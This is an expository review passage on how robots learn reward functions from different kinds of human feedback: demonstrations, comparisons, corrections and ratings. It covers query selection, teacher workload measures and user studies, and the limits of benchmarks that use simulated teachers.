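Fitzgerald and colleagues set β to 20 for every type of feedback. With that value, a teacher picks the better of two movements 88% of the time when their scores differ by a tenth of a point, and practically always when they differ by a whole point. They set the cost of a demonstration at 20, a correction at 15, a preference at 10 and a yes/no rating at 5. They chose these costs as examples rather than measuring them in people.

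The logarithm in the fourth step reduces a fourfold difference in cost between a demonstration and a rating to less than twofold. In the shelf example with no errors, INQUIRE's rule would choose the demonstration, which scores 0.67 against 0.50 for the rating. Dividing by the cost itself would favour the rating, which gives 0.16 bits per unit of cost against 0.10 for the demonstration. If the costs stand for minutes of a worker's time, dividing by the cost itself seems more natural.

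Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE on four simulated problems, with 20 queries each. With costs left out, the first query was for a demonstration and the later ones were for preferences in three of the problems: controlling a linear system, landing a spacecraft and arranging toppings on a pizza. The spacecraft problem sometimes included later queries for demonstrations too. The fourth problem was to estimate eight numbers directly, and it did not allow demonstrations. Its first 14 to 18 queries were for corrections and the rest were for preferences. With costs included, more queries were for yes/no ratings, though at different stages in different problems.

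On average across the problems, INQUIRE learned better than methods limited to one type of query, and better than a method that always takes three demonstrations and then asks for preferences. Its advantage was clearest when the robot had to make every query from the same starting situation. Later demonstrations from the same place are likely to repeat the first, so always taking three probably wastes two queries.

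The main weakness of these tests is that the teacher was a program that gave optimal answers. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a separate β for each type as future work. The program also did not quite match INQUIRE's assumptions, since it gave a thumbs-up to any movement above a threshold, while INQUIRE treats a thumbs-up as a choice of that movement over all the others. So the tests support switching between types, but a designer should not copy the order in which INQUIRE used them. With a worker who demonstrates badly, a comparison might be a better first query.

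Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* why demonstrations tend to come first and comparisons later when teachers make no mistakes. They measure how many reward functions remain consistent with the answers so far. If these are all equally likely, halving their number gives the learner one bit of information. In a small grid, five demonstrations left the fewest reward functions, followed by five comparisons, five corrections and five emergency stops. With unlimited answers of one type, comparisons left the fewest.

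A demonstration shows only which behaviour is best. If the worker always puts the box on the first shelf, the robot never learns whether the second is better than the third, which it will need to know when the first is full. Comparisons can rank any two options, so the robot can learn the whole order from enough of them, though it may need many. When Larian and colleagues varied the number of answers from 1 to 20, demonstrations did better throughout, and comparisons came close only at about 15. They drew the queries at random, so a robot that chose its comparisons well might catch up sooner.

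Choosing questions at random can even change the usual ranking. In a second set of grids, where the learner had to avoid lava, randomly chosen emergency stops taught it more than randomly chosen comparisons. The stops tended to come just before the lava, while two random paths rarely differed in whether they touched it.

Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited feedback of every type can leave the reward function uncertain if it all comes from one environment. If every shelf in the training aisle is at the same height, no demonstration, rating or comparison there can show whether the worker wants heavy boxes kept low, so the robot would have to ask in an aisle with shelves at different heights.

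## How the form of teaching affects the teacher

The calculations of information gain take the teacher's error rate as given, but it depends partly on what the robot asks the teacher to do. A worker who can easily tell which of two shelves is correct may still steer the robot's arm to the wrong one, and will probably steer worse at the end of a shift.

Cui, Koppol and colleagues treat teaching as a task in its own right. When a robot is learning to restock a shelf, the worker's task is to supply data it can learn from, and someone who is excellent at restocking may be poor at teaching it. Scoring a teacher directly would mean comparing their feedback with the best possible feedback, but Cui and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no ground truth for this. They instead rely on low workload and high usability, which tend to go with good performance.

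Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. They often average the six ratings. The System Usability Scale (SUS) asks how far people agree with statements about a system, such as that it was easy to use. The survey cites evidence that people perform worse as workload rises, and that they tend to perform better with interfaces they like. It also cites a study of a computer task in which the two measures overlapped little, so using both may predict performance better than using one. This evidence comes mainly from tasks other than teaching a machine, so applying it to teachers is an extrapolation.

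### Conditions that change how people teach

The same person may teach differently depending on how the learner behaves. A passive learner trains on a fixed set of examples, while an active learner selects the examples predicted to be most informative and requests them from the teacher. An online learner updates its model between batches and shows the result, so a worker who sees it drop a bottle can give more demonstrations with bottles. An offline learner collects all the examples before training, which takes less of the worker's time but doesn't let the worker see which examples are missing while collecting them.

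People also demonstrate differently when they know that a learner is watching. A worker who only wants to fill the shelf will move the arm straight there, but one who wants to teach the robot to stay away from glass may make an exaggerated detour. The detour makes restocking less efficient but helps show the robot what to avoid. A robot that assumes every demonstration is optimal will copy the detour.

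The last condition is what the teacher believes about the learner. Cui, Koppol and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Erin Hedlund and colleagues, who found that a robot's performance affects people's opinion of the robot and of their own teaching. The robot's questions can affect these beliefs too. Suppose the robot has learned the right shelf but not the right speed, and asks the worker to compare a fast movement and a slow one that both end at the wrong shelf. The answer would be informative, but the worker may well conclude that the robot still hasn't learned where the box goes.

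Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2022) write in *Here's What I've Learned* that people often find the questions that are most informative for a robot arbitrary and misleading. They propose a robot that chooses questions which also show the teacher what it has learned. In simulations, online surveys and in-person studies, robots using this approach learned as quickly as those using the best existing methods.

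A robot can also help its teacher by asking for easy demonstrations first and harder ones later. In a user study from *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), people guided this way afterwards adapted their teaching to the robot significantly better than people guided by an earlier method, and the robot learned more. The two groups reported about the same workload, but the researchers suspect that an awkward joystick affected those scores more than the order of the requests did.

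Interaction types are harder to compare because the learner's role often differs between them. Preferences usually go to an active learner, which has to choose the options for the teacher to compare, whereas demonstrations often go to a passive one. If a study finds that preferences are easier to give than demonstrations, the result may be partly due to this difference between learners.

### The user study of all four types

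The survey's main evidence about teachers comes from an experiment by Koppol and colleagues. They recruited 150 people online and kept the 144 who completed it properly. Half worked on landing a simulated spacecraft upright between two flags, and half on one-word captions for images. Each person answered five questions of each type, and the team balanced the order of the types across participants. The ranks show which types people said they would choose, with 1 the most popular.

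| Type | Lunar lander | Rank | Image captions | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | Fly the lander from the keyboard | 1 | Type a caption | 3 |
| Categorizing | Give a video of a flight a thumbs up or down | 3 | Give a caption a thumbs up or down | 1 |
| Sorting | Pick the better of two flights | 2 | Pick the better of two captions | 2 |
| Evaluating | Mark the best part of a flight with a slider | 4 | Mark the parts of the image that best justify a caption | 4 |

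Evaluating did worst in both domains. People rated it significantly more mentally demanding, frustrating, needlessly complex and difficult to use than each of the other types, and it took them the longest. The other differences were smaller. With the lander, people found Sorting more demanding than Categorizing, and they were more confident in their answers when Showing or Categorizing than when Sorting or Evaluating. With the images, they were most confident when Showing, even though they ranked it third.

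Koppol and colleagues expected teaching to get harder as the number of possible answers grew, but showing, which has by far the most possible answers, was among the easiest types. They suggest that people take mental shortcuts. For example, a pilot doesn't consider every possible flight, and someone writing a caption doesn't run through every word they know.

The study also included a more objective measure of mental load. During every task, participants had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. Slower reactions are supposed to indicate a higher load. With the images, people reacted fastest during Evaluating, the type they rated hardest. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people spent longer on the hard questions and so had more chances to respond to the circle. Reaction times may also have differed because people could look away from a still image but not from a falling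 spacecraft. If so, they partly measure how continuously a task holds the teacher's attention. This could matter in a warehouse, where a worker steering a robot arm may also have to watch for forklifts.

The results may not transfer directly to the warehouse robot, because the team deliberately chose the simplest version of each type. Showing meant pressing a few keys or typing a word, which is much easier than steering a real arm. Evaluating meant selecting the best part of a flight or an image. Participants didn't correct anything, although the survey's own example of Evaluating is correcting a robot's grip, so the low ratings may apply more to this kind of critique than to corrections. The team also used only one item from NASA-TLX and three from SUS to avoid tiring people.

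More importantly, Koppol and colleagues did not train a model on the participants' answers. They also did not measure accuracy, which the survey uses to define human performance. Instead, they estimated performance from response times and confidence. Their results cover only the effect of interaction type on the teacher's experience. The study did not test the remaining assumptions, that this experience affects the data and that the data affect the outcome.

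### Whether easier teaching leads to better learning

Several studies from 2026 have begun to fill the gap the survey noted between the teacher's experience and what the machine learns. They measure both the teacher's workload and how well the machine learns, but each compares different ways of asking the teacher within a single interaction type.

In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a system that learns from people's preferences between pairs of movements. The system samples different guesses about what the person wants, plans the best movement under each guess, and asks about the pair that would be most informative. It also varies the imagined surroundings, for example by changing the surface of a road, to bring out differences between the guesses. In their user study, 25 people answered six questions per task with each of three systems. The tasks were to carry a cup across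 a table without passing over electronics and to deliver food while avoiding asphalt roads. The table gives medians. Accuracy is the correlation between the learned and intended reward functions, and ease is on a scale from 1 to 7.

| How the system generates its questions | Accuracy, table | Accuracy, delivery | Workload | Ease of choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 1.83 | 6.0 |
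| Random movements in random surroundings | 0.75 | 0.57 | 2.67 | 4.5 |
| Variations on the current best guess | 0.51 | 0.38 | 2.33 | 5.0 |

These three systems give mixed support to the idea that easier questions produce better data. CRED had the most accurate results and the lowest workload, but its questions were also chosen to be more informative, which alone could explain the accuracy. Of the other two, random movements gave more accurate rewards than variations on the best guess, despite a higher median workload.

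Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied demonstrations in *Robots That Know What to Ask*. When people demonstrate a task, the features they pay attention to vary little from one demonstration to the next, while those they neglect vary a lot. A robot can use this to detect a neglected feature, such as the distance between a coffee cup and a laptop, and say that it is unsure about that feature. Twelve people moved a real robot arm by hand under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current attempt, and after an explanation naming the neglected feature.

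The new demonstrations improved the learned reward function only when people had heard the explanation. The gain was about 2% of the range between the worst and best movements, compared with losses of nearly 2% in the other two conditions. Average workload did not differ significantly between conditions (25.6 with the explanation, 28.1 without guidance and 28.3 after watching the robot). Demonstrations took about equally long in all three, and people did not clearly prefer any condition.

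A further analysis suggests that most of the gain came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations, which the survey's graph separates from teaching quality as feedback interpretation. After an explanation, the robot gave more weight to the feature it had named, on the assumption that the person had concentrated on it. When the team removed this weighting, the gain turned into a loss of 1.7%. When they applied it in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. People did change their demonstrations, and they paid less attention to features the robot hadn't named.

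The same team tried preferences instead in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026), which tested two aids. The robot could discard whatever the earlier demonstrations had implied about the neglected feature, so that its questions would concentrate on that feature, and it could tell the person which feature to look at when answering. Twelve people tried every combination. Each aid significantly improved the learned reward function, and using both improved it more. Telling people which feature to look at also reduced their workload and made the questions easier to answer, while the better-targeted questions had no effect on workload.

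One change improved learning and made teaching easier, while another improved only learning, so a designer can't use workload as a substitute for measuring what the robot learned. In both of the team's user studies, the robot always named the right feature. A robot in a warehouse would sometimes name the wrong one and misdirect the worker's attention.

### What an answer costs the teacher

A designer choosing between 20 demonstrations and 200 ratings needs to know how much of a burden each places on the teacher. Cui, Koppol and colleagues list a common measure of this burden as an open problem. Researchers mostly use the duration of the interaction, the teacher's self-reported mental load, or both. Duration doesn't distinguish a minute of pushing a heavy robot arm from a minute of watching a video. Self-reports could capture the difference, but they vary enormously between people.

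In the October study, Merker and colleagues compared the workload of 12 people who answered preference questions with an explanation and 12 people who had given demonstrations with an explanation in the earlier study. Average physical demand was 3.8 for preferences and 31.7 for demonstrations. Average overall workload was 17.4 and 24.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the physical item, the averages were 20.1 and 22.7, so physical demand accounts for about two thirds of the gap in the overall score. Answering preference questions took much less physical effort than giving demonstrations, but there is little sign that it took much less mental effort.

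This comparison is between separate groups that did different amounts of teaching. People in one study filled in the questionnaire after giving 20 preferences, and people in the other did so after six demonstrations and some practice. The comparison also leaves out how much the robot learned from each group.

An overall score can hide differences in mental effort too. In *EgoAsk* (2026), 18 people taught a household robot about their belongings. Their average NASA-TLX workload was 3.13 when they decided for themselves what to tell the robot, and 3.01 and 3.09 with two systems in which the robot asked questions. People worried less about leaving something out when the robot asked, but none of the six NASA-TLX items covers that worry. Sixteen of the 18 ranked one of the questioning systems first.

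The survey points to one proposal for a better measure, by Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*. Earlier methods often chose the question whose answer the robot could least predict. Bıyık and colleagues use information gain, which can be written as a difference between two uncertainties:

gain = H(c) − E[H(c | ω)]

The first term is how unsure the robot is about the answer c. The second is how unsure the *person* would be, averaged over the robot's guesses ω about what the person wants. This version gives the same result as the survey's formula but makes it clear why easy questions are useful.

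Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to a worker caring most about speed and caring most about keeping a box level. It could offer a fast, tilted movement and a slow, level one. If the worker would choose the movement that matches their priority 95% of the time, the robot's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit and the worker's is 0.29 bits. The information gain is the difference, 0.71 bits. If the robot offered two nearly identical movements, the worker would have to guess, so both uncertainties would be 1 bit and the gain would be zero. A method that measured only the robot's uncertainty would rate the two questions equally. In simulations and a user study, Bıyık and colleagues found that their method produced easier questions and faster learning.

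A question can be easy in this sense and still be tedious, for example if the worker has to watch two long videos to reach an obvious answer. The proposal therefore includes a separate cost, which, as the survey describes it, depends on how long the question takes, how complex it is and how similar it is to earlier ones. The robot should stop asking when the value of the best remaining question is less than its cost. Someone still has to decide how many bits a minute of a worker's time is worth. The measure also covers only comparisons, so a designer can't use it to decide whether to ask for a demonstration instead, and INQUIRE's costs for different types of query were only illustrative.

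It might be more practical to measure the effort of the whole teaching task. Merker and colleagues expect good explanations to save effort mainly by reducing the number of demonstrations a robot needs, but their experiment could not show this because everyone gave the same number. If people could stop once the robot reached a set standard, researchers could compare total time and workload for any interaction type without estimating the effort each answer takes.

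### Benchmarks without live teachers

An experiment like that needs people, but most benchmarks don't involve them. Cui, Koppol and colleagues note that existing benchmarks replace teachers with recorded datasets or trained expert programs, so they can't be used to compare interaction types. The researchers call for efficient ways to test these systems with real or simulated people.

Metz and colleagues built the simulated version for their six types of feedback. They tested it in ten environments: six in which a body had to run, walk, hop or swim, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. Programs that had access to the true reward function generated about 10,000 pieces of feedback of each type. A person would need more than 40 hours to give that many pieces of one type at the pace of the demonstrations in Merker and colleagues' first study.

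With error-free feedback, descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best results, though demonstrations worked best in the swimming task. Metz and colleagues then added comparable amounts of noise to every type of feedback. As noise increased, the reward functions learned from ratings and comparisons moved furthest from the true one, while those learned from descriptions were more stable. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final behaviour, particularly with corrections. The team explains that noise mostly affects pairs of nearly equal quality, which keeps the learner from giving too much weight to small differences.

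Combining the types by averaging their six learned reward functions matched the best single type for one running body, but for a walking body it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse. In the experiments, a reward function could also correlate well with the true one and still produce poor behaviour, or correlate badly and produce nearly expert behaviour. This is a reason for caution about the accuracy figures in Tung and colleagues' user study, which are correlations of the same kind.

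These experiments can't show how much noise each type of feedback would contain if people gave it. Metz and colleagues deliberately made the noise comparable across types, but the user study by Koppol and colleagues suggests that some types are much harder for people than others. Descriptions tolerate noise well in the simulation, but this helps little if workers find it hard to assign a number to a whole category of movements. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that their noise model is simple and recommend fitting it to measurements from people.

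Recent work models human error in more detail. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 users with different priorities, who each labelled movements as good or bad. They adapted five kinds of error from B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark for learning from preferences. In B-Pref, a simulated teacher may choose somewhat randomly, give too much weight to the end of a movement, press the wrong button, skip a question or call two options equal. Kim and colleagues picked one kind of error at random for each label, which changed 16% of the labels at one setting and 28% at another. Their method, which groups users with similar priorities, kept most of its advantage at both settings.

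These scripts cover more of what people do than a single β can. But the errors are assigned at random, so the simulated users don't get tired or lose confidence in a robot that asks strange questions. Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

Tests with a simulated teacher can also fail to show what helps people, because the simulated teacher can be too competent. In the simulations for *Asking Smarter Questions*, explanations brought little lasting benefit and sometimes made the results worse. The simulated teacher could already weigh every feature at once, so telling it to focus on one removed information from its answers. The 12 human participants had to keep four objectives in mind, and the same kind of explanation helped them teach the robot better.
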